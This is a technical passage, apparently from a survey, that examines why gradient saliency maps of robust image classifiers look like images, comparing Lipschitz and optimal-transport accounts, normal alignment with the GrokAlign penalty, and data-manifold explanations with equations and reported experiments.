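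A network is 1-Lipschitz if each of its layers is. A matrix multiplication is 1-Lipschitz if the matrix's largest singular value is at most one. ReLU is also 1-Lipschitz, but Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* that a network of such matrices and ReLU units must be linear if its gradient has length one almost everywhere. They therefore replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values in small groups and preserves the gradient's length because it only rearranges them.

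They were also among the first to report readable saliency maps without adversarial training. On MNIST, the gradients of their Lipschitz networks were interpretable, while those of a standard network were not. They showed the pictures but did not explain the difference.

### When the score is the distance

A certificate can equal the true margin at most, and may be much smaller. A score that equals the margin on one side of the boundary and minus the margin on the other is a signed distance function.

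Its gradient follows from the slope limit. Let $p$ be the boundary point nearest to $x$, with $f(x)>0$. Along the straight line from $x$ to $p$, the score falls from $\|x-p\|$ to zero over a distance of $\|x-p\|$, so it falls at the maximum rate all the way. The gradient can't be longer than one, so wherever it exists it must be the unit vector pointing from $p$ to $x$. This gives

$$p=x-f(x)\,\nabla f(x).$$

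The saliency map is then a recipe for the smallest change of class, with the score as the size of the step.

For example, let the boundary be a circle of radius 4 around $c=(11,-2)$, and let the image be $x=(3,4)$. The centre is 10 away, so the signed distance $\|x-c\|-4$ is 6. Its gradient at $x$ is $(-0.8,\,0.6)$, which points directly away from the centre. A step of 6 in the opposite direction reaches $(7.8,\,0.4)$, the nearest point on the circle. The function $\|x-c\|^2-16$ has the same boundary and the same gradient direction, but its linearised margin is $84/20=4.2$, not 6.

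In this example the gradient is perpendicular to the image, since $3\times(-0.8)+4\times0.6=0$. The alignment is therefore zero even though the margin exceeds the image's length, and the whole score comes from the offset term. So the Lipschitz view predicts that the gradient will look like the difference between the image and the nearest boundary point, which is a different kind of resemblance from the one the margin identity predicts.

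### The slope limit does not choose the boundary

Limiting the slope can't by itself make a saliency map readable. Every ordinary ReLU network has some finite Lipschitz constant $L$. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing the scores by $L$ gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same boundary, accuracy and robustness. Its saliency maps change only in scale. The constraint also allows very complicated boundaries, and Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

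Even an exact signed distance function can have an unreadable gradient. In the Gaussian example of a visible shape and a faint texture, dividing the most accurate classifier's weights by their length makes its score an exact signed distance to the boundary. The saliency map still shows almost only the texture, because changing the texture is the shortest way to reach the boundary.

Training can lower an ordinary network's loss just by scaling up its scores. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the slope limit keeps the score at an image from exceeding the margin there, so once the score reaches the margin, training can raise it further only by moving the boundary away from the image.

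Which images benefit depends on the loss. Béthune and colleagues multiply the score by a factor $\tau$ before computing the cross-entropy. For small $\tau$, training maximises the average certificate, with certificates for misclassified images counted as negative, just as small weights make a linear classifier maximise its average margin. For large $\tau$, the network behaves much like an unconstrained one.

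### The transport argument

Maximising the average certificate is equivalent to a problem about moving one class onto the other. A transport plan matches images from one class, with distribution $\mu$, to images from the other, with distribution $\nu$, using each image in proportion to its frequency. The optimal plan has the smallest average distance between partners. By a theorem known as Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality,

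$$\min_{\text{plans}}\ \mathbb E\,\|x-z\| \;=\; \max_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\ \mathbb E_{\mu}[f]-\mathbb E_{\nu}[f].$$

For any partners $x$ and $z$, the slope limit gives $f(x)-f(z)\le\|x-z\|$. The two averages can be equal only if this is an equality for almost every pair. The best $f$ therefore falls at the maximum rate along the line from $x$ to its partner, and

$$\nabla f(x)=\frac{x-z}{\|x-z\|}.$$

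The saliency map is the image minus its partner from the other class, scaled to length one.

In the Gaussian example, one class is a shifted copy of the other, so the optimal transport plan moves every image by the difference between the class means. The gradient is then parallel to that difference everywhere, which removes the tilt completely. The result is the nearest-centroid classifier, which misclassifies 16% of the images.

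This inaccuracy is a general problem. Béthune and colleagues proved that there are pairs of classes with no overlap on which every solution of the pure transport problem has an error rate close to one half. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization*, therefore added a hinge term, which penalises scores that fall short of a chosen margin $m$:

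$$\mathbb E_\nu[f]-\mathbb E_\mu[f]+\lambda\,\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,m-y f(x))\big].$$

They proved that minimising this loss still solves a transport problem, but with looser constraints. For $m=1$, the transport plan may give some images up to $1+\lambda$ times the minimum weight.

Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues had observed in experiments that attacks on such networks follow the gradient towards the other class, and in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2022) they proved it for the exact minimiser. Suppose there is a gap between the two classes and $m$ is less than twice its width. The minimiser then classifies every image correctly, so the line from an image $x$ to its partner crosses the boundary. The score falls at rate one along this line, so the crossing is exactly $|f(x)|$ away from $x$. No boundary point can be closer than the certificate, so this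 is the nearest one. The gradient at $x$ therefore gives the direction of both the shortest attack and a real member of the other class.

### Measurements of saliency quality and human attention

Serrurier and colleagues compared networks trained with this loss with unconstrained networks of similar size. One test, μFidelity, replaces random groups of pixels with noise and correlates the drop in the score with the importance the map gives those pixels. On ImageNet, the correlation for plain saliency maps was 0.240 for the transport-trained network and 0.004 for the ordinary one. On Fashion-MNIST it was 0.156 against −0.001, but on photographs of cats and dogs the two networks were close, at 0.091 and 0.080. The transport-trained networks' maps were also more stable under small random changes to the image.

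These scores show that the maps better predict how the network responds to altered pixels, but not that they help people more. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 participants in which no such fidelity measure predicted whether an explanation was useful in practice.

A second test used ClickMe, a dataset of human judgements about which parts of an ImageNet photograph matter for recognising the object. The alignment score below is the rank correlation between the saliency map and those judgements, divided by the agreement between people.

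| ImageNet network | Accuracy | Alignment with human attention |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 0.33 |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 0.33 |
| ResNet-50 trained to match human attention | 77.0% | 0.44 |
| Transport-trained ResNet-50 | 67.0% | 0.54 |
| Larger transport-trained ResNet-50 | 70.0% | 0.57 |

The transport-trained networks beat even the network that another group had trained on human attention. The adversarially trained network did no better than the ordinary one. However, it had lost only 1.2 points of accuracy, far fewer than MadryLab's robust ResNet-50, so it was probably trained with a small perturbation budget. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about strongly robust networks.

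Another test gave a more even result. It used images that pair a digit with an uninformative block, a design introduced in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* In an ordinary network, 43.8% of the top 2.5% of gradient entries fell in the block. Both adversarial and transport training brought this below 1%. Among the top 30% of entries, the block's share was 29.9% with adversarial training and 32.9% with transport training.

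None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the transport term, because the networks trained with it also used GroupSort instead of ReLU, had constrained weights and lacked ordinary batch normalisation. The term may not be necessary for readable gradients. The MNIST networks of Anil and colleagues had them too, and the robustness experiments in the same paper used a hinge loss without a transport term.

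### Where the transport argument stops

The proof guarantees that the gradient points towards a member of the other class, but that member may differ from the image only in a faint pattern. A large hinge weight $\lambda$ makes this more likely. On ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues set $\lambda=500$ and $m=0.05$. In the Gaussian example, these values penalize errors so heavily that the best solution separates most images by their texture. The looser transport plan pairs an image with one of nearly the same shape and the opposite texture, so the gradient is again a texture map, although the theorem about its direction still holds.

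So the transport argument rules out tilt only when the transport term has enough influence. The readable ImageNet maps were produced with a very large weight on the hinge term and a modified multi-class loss that the two-class theorems don't cover. Something else may be keeping the faint patterns out of those maps, such as the architecture or the difficulty of reaching the exact minimum.

*Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses the same loss to learn a boundary for a single class, alternating between generating negative examples and training the network to separate them from the real data. The gradient then gives the direction out of the class, and following it need not produce anything a person would recognise.

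The recipe works best on simpler images. Serrurier and colleagues added moustaches to faces or opened their mouths by taking one step along the gradient. To make the change clear, they often went 5 to 20 times as far as the score indicated, though changing the label alone would not require going so far past the boundary. They concede that such steps on ImageNet did not produce a convincing member of another class, although the saliency maps scored well. The quality of those maps is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned a transport plan.

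### Transport without a generative model

The transport plan depends on the distributions of both classes, so this explanation uses more than the boundary and its distance from one image. For example, adding many photographs of white cats to the training set can change the best matching, and therefore the gradients at images of other cats. But the plan doesn't require a generative model, a probability density or a data manifold. Training uses only average scores over labelled images, and for a finite training set the plan is a matching between two sets of points that depends on the distances between them.

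The Gaussian example shows how this account differs from one based on the score of the data distribution. The transport direction is the difference of the means for any covariance, while the difference between the class scores depends on the covariance and leans towards the texture.

The price of avoiding a generative model is that the theorem says little about new photographs. We can see the gap by working out the exact solution for a finite training set. If an image and its partner have the same norm and are a distance $d$ apart, the cosine between the image and the gradient is

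$$\frac{\langle x,\,x-z\rangle}{\|x\|\,\|x-z\|}=\frac{d}{2\|x\|}.$$

Two unrelated photographs, each with a norm of 200, are about 137 apart, which gives a cosine of 0.34 between one photograph and the difference between the two. Even pairs at half that distance would give 0.17, several times the 0.015 to 0.03 estimated for adversarially trained networks. The saliency map at a training photograph of a cat would show the whole cat with a negative of a particular dog laid over it.

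Serrurier and colleagues report that, in their cat-and-dog network, the gradient at a cat mainly marked the colour of the eyes and the size of the nose. These features tend to separate cats from dogs, and the map leaves out most of the other differences between two particular photographs. The matching between training images doesn't explain this selection, which must come from how the network generalises.

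## The normal-alignment view: gradients that copy the training input when data are sparse

The transport argument pairs each training image with one from the other class. In *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues instead treat each training input on its own. They study data for which the idea of a data manifold is little help, either because there are too few samples to trace a surface or because the inputs are discrete, as in modular arithmetic. They argue that for such data, the best classifier's gradient at each training input is a scaled copy of that input.

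### Normal alignment and sparse data

The Jacobian $J_x$ is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the class scores at $x$, so it contains the saliency maps of all classes at once. A classifier is normal-aligned to a training set if, at every training input $x_i$,

$$J_{x_i}=c_i\,x_i^\top$$

for some vector $c_i$ with one number per class. Every saliency map at $x_i$ is then the training image itself, and the maps for different classes differ only in sign and strength.

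"Sparse" here describes the training set, not a gradient with few large entries. A training set is sparse for a family of classifiers if some normal-aligned members of the family can change the loss at any one training input without changing it at the others. Sparsity therefore depends on the model as well as the data, and almost any training set can be sparse if the network is large enough.

A network with one hidden ReLU unit per training image can fit the training data with gradients that copy the inputs. The images are scaled to length one, and $m_i$ is the largest inner product of $x_i$ with another training image. Unit $i$ has weights $x_i$ and bias $-(1+m_i)/2$, so it outputs $(1-m_i)/2$ at its own image and zero at all the others. Since only unit $i$ is active at $x_i$, the gradient of every class score there is proportional to $x_i$, and the unit's output weights can be chosen to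 produce any scores there.

This solution needs larger output weights and has a smaller margin when images are close together. For a score of 1, the output weight must be $2/(1-m_i)$, which is 2 if the image is perpendicular to its neighbours and 20 if $m_i=0.9$. The unit switches off after a step of length $(1-m_i)/2$, where all the scores tie at zero, so at $m_i=0.9$ the margin is only 0.05. The gradient is still a perfect copy of the image, but the bias cancels most of the inner product, so perfect alignment doesn't guarantee a large margin.

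### A matched filter that changes with the input

A matched filter bank compares a signal with one template per class and picks the class with the largest inner product. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) describe a ReLU network as a matched filter bank whose templates are the rows of the Jacobian. For a known signal in white noise, the best template of a given length is the signal itself.

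A network's templates change from one linear piece to the next, unlike the fixed templates of a radar receiver. At a training image $x_i$, all the templates of a normal-aligned classifier are multiples of $x_i$. They differ only by the numbers in $c_i$, so these numbers alone decide the label, and the network has in effect stored a label for that image.

The comparison also leaves out the offset, which can greatly affect accuracy. When Balestriero and Baraniuk classified CIFAR-10 test images by the inner products alone, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 66.5% for a network trained with biases, and from 80.6% to 34.6% for one that also used batch normalisation. A network trained with neither reached 76.0%, so templates can classify well on their own if the network is trained without an offset.

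### The lowest loss under a limit on the Jacobian

Theorem 1 of Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues concerns a convex, differentiable loss and a sparse training set. It limits the Jacobian and the offset vector $b$ at each training input:

$$\|J_{x_i}\|_F^2+\|b_{x_i}\|^2\le\alpha,$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $J$. Under this limit, the classifier with the lowest loss is normal-aligned.

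Without the offset, this is the representer theorem applied to one image at a time. The part of each row perpendicular to $x$ doesn't affect the scores $Jx$ but uses up some of the limit, so removing it allows better scores. The sparsity assumption justifies treating each image this way.

To include the offset, we append a 1 to the image and treat the offset as an extra column of the Jacobian. The optimum is then a multiple of the extended image. For $x=(3,4)$, if two classes' entries in $c$ differ by $k$, the lead is $26k$, with $25k$ from the image and $k$ from the offset.

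The argument implies alignment only if the limit binds. With cross-entropy it always does, because higher scores keep lowering the loss. Squared error reaches zero at a finite score, so a loose limit allows perpendicular noise without raising the loss.

The loss also determines the maps of the wrong classes. With cross-entropy and $C$ classes, each wrong class's map is a negative copy of the image, $C-1$ times weaker than the correct class's copy. On ImageNet, the maps of the 999 wrong classes would all be the same faint negative. With squared error, they would be blank. *Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already proved the cross-entropy case for images of length one, under the heading "Dataset Memorization", and *Mad Max* gives a similar result.

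Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues compare their limit to weight decay, but weight decay penalises weights that all the inputs share, which changes the outcome. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies two-layer ReLU networks on nearly perpendicular inputs of length $\sqrt d$. A robust network exists, again with one unit per input, and its margins are of the same order as the input length. Yet gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, once it has fitted the data, tends towards networks in which a single small perturbation can change the predicted label of every training input. This perturbation is proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label of $\pm1$. With about $d$ inputs, the length of the perturbation stays bounded as $d$ grows.

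An example with 200 perpendicular inputs of equal length, 100 in each class, suggests why. A network with one unit per class can produce the same scores as a network with one unit per input, with a tenth of the total squared weight. Its saliency map at any input is the sum of the 100 inputs in that class, which has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each of them. In this example, a penalty on the weights therefore favours a map that combines the inputs of a class over one that copies a single input, although the data are sparse in the sense of the theorem.

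### A ceiling on the local margin

Theorem 2 states that the aligned classifier also has the largest possible local margin. Consider an affine classifier $g(z)=Jz+b$ that gives $x$ its correct class $y$. For a rival class, let $W$ be the difference between the two rows of $J$ and $\beta$ the difference between the two offsets. The theorem assumes $|\beta|/\|W\|\le\lambda$ for every rival. The distance from $x$ to the tie with that rival is then

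$$\frac{|\langle W,x\rangle+\beta|}{\|W\|}\;\le\;\frac{|\langle W,x\rangle|}{\|W\|}+\frac{|\beta|}{\|W\|}\;\le\;\|x\|+\lambda.$$

The first inequality is Etmann and colleagues' bound, which says that the margin is at most the binarised alignment plus the offset distance. The second caps the alignment at the norm of the image, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Together they limit the margin of every classifier that satisfies the assumption. To reach this ceiling, $W$ must point along $x$, and the offset must favour the correct class by the full amount allowed. The earlier bound described how margin and alignment can differ for a given classifier, whereas the ceiling implies that the gradient of the lead is a copy of the image when the margin is as large as possible.

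The classifier from Theorem 1 has an offset distance of $1/\|x\|$, so it reaches the ceiling when $\lambda=1/\|x\|$. For $x=(3,4)$, its margin is $26/5=5+0.2=5.2$. With a larger $\lambda$, an aligned classifier with a larger offset would have a larger margin.

The ceiling limits the linearised margin, because it applies to the affine formula at $x$ extended beyond its polytope. True margins on photographs can't come near it. For photographs with a norm of 200, the ceiling is at least 200, but two unrelated photographs can't both have margins above about 69. By the same inequalities, a margin $\rho$ guarantees only that the cosine is at least $(\rho-\lambda)/\|x\|$, and this bound is at most 0.03 for a typical robust ImageNet network.

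### The ban on near-zero gradients

Without the assumption about $\lambda$, Theorem 2 would be false. If the Jacobian is zero and the offset favours the correct class, no perturbation changes the affine classifier's label, so the local margin is infinite. There is also no gradient to display. As $W$ shrinks towards zero with $\beta$ fixed, the ratio $|\beta|/\|W\|$ grows without limit, so any finite $\lambda$ excludes this case.

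Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues argue that ordinary regularisation excludes it too. Suppose weight decay keeps the norm of the offset vector below $B$, and the correct class must lead by at least $\gamma$. The offset can supply at most $\sqrt2B$ of that lead, and the gradient has to supply the rest:

$$\|W\|\ge\frac{\gamma-\sqrt2\,B}{\|x\|}.$$

This helps only if $\gamma$ is larger than $\sqrt2B$. They tested the idea on 1,000 MNIST digits, combining adversarial training and weight decay with a penalty on the Jacobian. Only a strong penalty drove the Jacobians to zero, and accuracy then fell severely.

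In principle, though, a network could be flat around its training images and steep between the classes. It could then be accurate and robust but have no usable gradient at those images. The theorem's assumptions exclude such networks, so it doesn't show that robustness by itself produces a readable map.

### Removing the perpendicular part

Ordinary training has no direct reason to remove noise from the gradient. If a row of the Jacobian contains a vector $u$ perpendicular to $x$, then $\langle u,x\rangle=0$, so $u$ affects neither the score at $x$ nor the loss there. Noise in the input exposes it. For a perturbation $\epsilon$ small enough to stay on the same linear piece, the scores change by $J\epsilon$, which includes the contribution of $u$. If each coordinate of $\epsilon$ is independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then

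$$\mathbb E\,\|J\epsilon\|^2=\sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2.$$

Penalising the change in the scores under slight noise is the same as penalising the squared norm of the Jacobian. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues add this penalty to the training loss and call it GrokAlign.

In the two-pixel example, the fragile weight vector $(-3.7,\,3.4)$ has a squared length of 25.25. Its part along the image $(3,4)$ accounts for 0.25 of this and produces the entire score of 2.5. The perpendicular part accounts for the other 25. Removing it leaves $(0.3,\,0.4)$, which gives the same score, cuts the penalty by 99% and raises the margin from 0.5 to 5.

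GrokAlign estimates the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian without computing the full matrix. It draws a random weight for each class, computes the gradient of the weighted sum of scores, and uses the squared length of that gradient as the estimate. One draw per image was enough in the experiments. Scaling up the scores can reduce a penalty on the loss gradient, but it increases GrokAlign's penalty because it enlarges the Jacobian. On MNIST, GrokAlign produced more alignment than a penalty on the perpendicular part alone.

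The description of ordinary training holds for one input at a time. A direction perpendicular to one training image usually isn't perpendicular to the others, so training on them keeps changing the weights along it. The initial random noise that Melamed and colleagues analysed persists only in directions perpendicular to all the training inputs, where weight decay slowly removes it. With a step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, about 37% of that noise would remain after 20,000 steps and less than 1% after 100,000.

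### Measurements of alignment

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues measure normal alignment by the cosine between each training input and the Jacobian's top right singular vector, the input direction to which the scores are most sensitive. When they trained a fully connected network with GrokAlign on 2,000 MNIST digits, alignment fell as they augmented the images with more random rotation, shifting and noise. In wide residual networks trained adversarially on CIFAR-10, alignment rose with capacity when the number of training images was fixed.

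Both trends fit the theory, since augmentation makes the data denser and more capacity makes it easier to treat each image separately. But the augmentation included Gaussian noise, which should remove perpendicular components and so raise alignment. The experiment varied noise, rotation and shift together, so it can't show whether the noise had that effect.

*GrokAlign*, an earlier preprint by Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025), provides the most visible evidence. It uses the centroid, which is the sum of the Jacobian's rows. The name comes from describing the network's polytopes as cells of a weighted Voronoi diagram, in which a cell's centre may lie outside the cell. A network is centroid-aligned if the centroid at each training input is a multiple of that input. Every normal-aligned network is centroid-aligned, but the converse is false.

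One experiment compared GrokAlign with weight decay alone, using a convolutional network without biases trained on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. With GrokAlign, the centroids at training images came to resemble those images, and accuracy under attack improved. With weight decay alone, the centroids stayed poorly aligned and robustness declined during training. For this loss, the centroid at the theoretical optimum is the saliency map of the correct class, so the centroid images are directly relevant to explaining readable saliency maps. With cross-entropy, the rows of the Jacobian sum to zero at the optimum, so the centroid cannot be used in place of a saliency map.

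One result in the same preprint fits the theory poorly. On MNIST with cross-entropy, the cosines between the Jacobian's rows and the training images ranged from −0.25 to 0.28 after ordinary training and from −0.51 to 0.48 with GrokAlign. After adversarial training they ranged from −0.25 to 0.27, almost the same as after ordinary training. If adversarially trained networks have readable gradients without an increase in normal alignment, something else must make those gradients readable. But this version of adversarial training was designed to speed up learning and used perturbations that depended on training accuracy, so the result may not hold for the standard method.

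### Grokking and tabular data

Most GrokAlign experiments concern grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but becomes accurate on new data only much later. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues counted the epochs, or passes through the training data, needed to reach a chosen test accuracy, and averaged the counts over ten random starts.

| Task | Test accuracy required | Ordinary training (epochs) | GrokAlign (epochs) |
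|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two coordinates among 40,000 | 95%, also with noise | 148 | 97 |
| Parity of three bits among 40 | 90% | 2,000 | 101 |
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 80% | 2,070 | 329 |
| MNIST, squared error | 80% | 7,630 | 1,170 |
| Addition modulo 61 | 99% | 265 | 166 |

These speed-ups are large and consistent, but they are weak evidence about saliency. The MNIST networks started with weights four times their usual size, which makes the Jacobian large and delays generalisation. A penalty on the Jacobian counteracts this whether or not the gradient ends up looking like a digit. In the earlier preprint, the penalty did not speed up a one-layer transformer learning modular addition unless its embedding matrices were frozen, apparently because the transformer normally solves the task with an algorithm that doesn't suit the penalty.

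Copying the input would not even be desirable in the XOR task. Two coordinates of ±1 determine the label, and the other 39,998 contain noise of ±0.05, which makes up about 98% of the input's squared length. A gradient confined to the two useful coordinates has a cosine of at most 0.14 with the input, so any higher cosine means the gradient is copying noise.

The tabular experiments use a Recursive Feature Machine, which predicts from similarities to the training inputs. A matrix $M$ sets how much each direction counts in the distance measure, and training repeatedly replaces $M$ with the average of $J^\top J$. For a normal-aligned classifier, this average is a weighted sum of the matrices $x_ix_i^\top$. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues therefore start $M$ from the covariance of the data instead of the identity matrix, calling the result a Recursive Feature Alignment Machine. Across the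 tabular datasets, average alignment rose from 0.31 to 0.38 and the attack success rate fell from 71.6% to 68.3%, while accuracy fell from 84.9% to 83.2%.

The change in attack success had a standard deviation of 14.2 points across datasets, over four times the average improvement, so robustness probably got worse on many of them. The boundary-tilting view explains the average improvement equally well. The machine's gradient is $M$ multiplied by another vector, so starting from the covariance suppresses directions in which the data hardly vary.

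### From training inputs to new photographs

The theorems describe the gradient only at training inputs, but published saliency maps are usually for new images. In the network with one unit per training image, a new image switches on a unit only if it is close enough to that unit's training image. The map shows that training image if one unit is on, and is blank if none are. Two unrelated photographs of typical contrast have a cosine of about 0.76, and a unit switches on only if the cosine is at least 0.88, so a new photograph unrelated to the training images would typically produce a blank map.

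A useful image classifier cannot have gradients aligned with the input everywhere. If the gradient of a score were a multiple of the input at every input, the score would depend only on the input's norm, and all photographs with the same norm would get the same label. Normal alignment can hold at separate training points, but somewhere between them the gradient has to point in a different direction from the input. This also explains why alignment should fall as augmentation fills in those gaps.

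ImageNet training uses over a million photographs, usually with heavy augmentation, and the gradients of robust ImageNet networks are readable on photographs they have never seen. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) shows centroids for two versions of ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. After averaging over small changes to the input, the centroid showed features of the image, such as edges, and was much clearer in the adversarially trained version. These pictures confirm the original observation with another kind of map. They are not evidence of normal alignment, because a normal-aligned map would reproduce the whole photograph, including the background, while the gradients of robust networks concentrate on edges.

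## The rival views: gradients that follow the data manifold or the score

Neither the margin identity nor normal alignment explains why the gradients of robust networks trace edges, but the data manifold can. A photograph shifted slightly sideways is still a natural photograph, so the change made by the shift is a direction along the manifold. This change is roughly proportional to the relief picture described earlier, which shows every vertical edge but has zero alignment with the photograph. If robust training turns the gradient towards the manifold's tangent space, the gradient can look like the image without being aligned with it.

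A low-dimensional manifold is at least a plausible assumption for small photographs. Melamed and colleagues found that 216 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variance.

### Off-manifold robustness and tangent gradients

Let $P$ be the projection onto the tangent space at $x$ and $P^\perp$ the projection onto the directions perpendicular to it. Let $u$ be Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate. Srinivas and colleagues measure relative off-manifold robustness by the ratio

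$$\frac{\mathbb E\,\big(f(x+P^\perp u)-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb E\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2}.$$

A small ratio means that the output responds mainly to the part of the noise that runs along the manifold. Their first theorem states that, as $\sigma$ goes to zero, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\|P^\perp\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2},$$

the share of the gradient's squared length that lies outside the tangent space. The proof is short. For small noise, $f$ changes by $\langle\nabla f,u\rangle$, whose mean square is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. The off-manifold part of the noise contributes $\sigma^2\|P^\perp\nabla f\|^2$, and dividing one by the other gives the result. For example, if the gradient has a component of length 3 in the tangent space and one of length 4 outside it, both ratios are 16/25. If training shortens the outside component to 1, they drop to 1/10.

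The proof works for any subspace, so the theorem, like the margin identity, is purely geometric. It turns the question of what the gradient looks like into one about which perturbations the network is insensitive to. Whether robust networks are insensitive to off-manifold perturbations needs a separate argument.

### The gradient of the best possible classifier

Part of that argument concerns the classifier we would build if we knew exactly how likely each image is within each class. For equally common classes, the gradient of its log-probability for class $i$ is

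$$\nabla\log p(i\mid x)=\nabla\log p(x\mid i)-\sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla\log p(x\mid j).$$

Each term on the right contains the score of one class's images. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and both appear equally often in front of every kind of background. The background then contributes the same vector $d$ to every class's score. The probabilities $p(j\mid x)$ sum to one, so the background's contribution to the gradient is $d-d=0$. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of the image the signal and the rest the distractor. They conclude that the gradient of the best classifier lies on the "signal manifold" and propose that gradients are readable exactly when they lie on it.

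They note that the distinction disappears in some tasks. In MNIST, the whole digit is informative and the background is empty. With many varied classes, the background can help predict the label, and the theorem then gives no reason to expect the map to leave it out.

The proof also makes the strong assumption that every class's score is tangent to the same manifold. In the Gaussian example of a visible shape and a faint texture, each class lies close to its own horizontal line, one at height 0.1 and the other at −0.1. The two scores point towards different lines and don't cancel, so the best classifier's gradient, $(1,\,1000)$, is almost perpendicular to both. Ilyas and colleagues' experiments with relabelled images suggest that photographs contain faint class-specific patterns of this kind, so the best classifier for photographs might have an unreadable gradient too.

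### Why robust training should act mostly off the manifold

Adversarial training and gradient penalties treat all directions alike, so it is not obvious why they should favour the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues answer by splitting the penalty:

$$\|\nabla f\|^2=\|P\,\nabla f\|^2+\|P^\perp\nabla f\|^2.$$

The training images all lie on the manifold. The network's output has to change along the manifold to give different images different labels, so shrinking the gradient's tangent component eventually raises the classification loss, while shrinking the off-manifold component does not. A penalty on the whole gradient should therefore remove the off-manifold component first and reduce the tangent component only when the penalty is strong enough to harm accuracy. This holds exactly for linear models with data in a subspace, by the earlier weight-decay argument.

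This reasoning takes the argument about the component perpendicular to a single image and applies it to all the natural images around that image. It assumes a manifold but no probabilities, so it is close to the boundary-tilting view. It has not been proved for deep networks, and Srinivas and colleagues list the lack of a rigorous explanation among their limitations.

### Three regimes of robustness

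To test the prediction, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several methods, including gradient penalties, randomised smoothing and $\ell_2$ adversarial training, each at many strengths. They estimated the tangent space at each image using an autoencoder, a network that here compressed the image to 128 numbers and reconstructed it. They then compared how much each classifier's output changed under random perturbations of equal length along and off the manifold.

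They also compared the gradients with an estimate of the score. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the image that a diffusion model returns when asked to remove noise of strength $\sigma$ from $x$, the estimated score is $(D(x,\sigma)-x)/\sigma^2$. To compare the two pictures they used LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity based on the activations that each picture produces in an older image classifier. The results on CIFAR-10 fall into three regimes:

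| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity along the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | High, falling | Roughly constant | High | Low, rising |
| "Bayes-aligned" robustness | Low | Roughly constant | Still fairly high | Highest |
| Excessive robustness | Low | Falling | Falls steeply | Falling |

The order is the one the penalty argument predicts, and it was the same across training methods. On ImageNet-64, which is ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, similarity to the score also rose with robustness and fell again in excessively robust networks. The tests on full-size ImageNet used only public robust networks, and similarity rose with robustness.

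The sensitivity measurements are weaker evidence for tangent gradients than they appear, because a network can be less sensitive off the manifold while most of its gradient still lies outside the tangent space. The estimated tangent space has 128 of 3,072 dimensions. If 4% of the gradient's squared length lies in that space, the network's typical response to perturbations of the same length is equal along and off the manifold. For half the squared length to lie there, the typical response along the manifold must be nearly five times the response off it.

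Comparing gradients with the score also has problems. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the diffusion model is only a stand-in for the best possible classifier. The score of a class also includes the background, which that classifier's gradient should omit. A denoiser applied to a clean photograph probably smooths away fine detail, so the estimated score will mostly show edges and would resemble any gradient that traces edges, whatever the reason.

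On CIFAR-10, the main comparison used the sum of the gradients of all ten class scores. Adding the same function to every class score can change that sum arbitrarily without affecting the probabilities, so the theorem about the best classifier doesn't apply to the sum. Repeating the comparison with the gradient of the predicted class and a class-conditional diffusion model gave the same pattern.

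### The share of the gradient in the tangent space

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, avoided estimating the tangent space by generating images from a known manifold. They trained a generative network on MNIST and used it to produce MNIST32, a new set of 1,024-pixel digit images, from codes of ten numbers. Differentiating the generator gives the exact ten-dimensional tangent space at every image.

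They measured the length of the gradient's projection onto the tangent space, divided by the gradient's full length. The average was 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 for one trained against $\ell_2$ perturbations, while a random direction gives about 0.1. In squared length, which the theorem of Srinivas and colleagues uses, these are roughly 10%, 46% and 1%. Robust training therefore turns the gradient towards the manifold, but about half of its squared length still lies outside the tangent space. Adversarial training also raised the share on the other datasets where they tried it, but they had to estimate those manifolds from real images.

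At the start of training, the gradient is no closer to the tangent space than a random direction would be. Early in ordinary training it quickly turns towards the manifold, then drifts away as the network fits the labels more closely. Adversarial training prevents the drift. Tanay and Griffin's SVMs behaved similarly when weaker regularisation let them fit the training digits more closely.

Bordt and colleagues split saliency maps into parts tangent and perpendicular to the data manifold and asked participants which part looked more structured. In 600 comparisons, participants chose the tangent part 580 times and never chose the perpendicular part. But a random tangent direction, which is unrelated to the network, also looks structured. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat tangency as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

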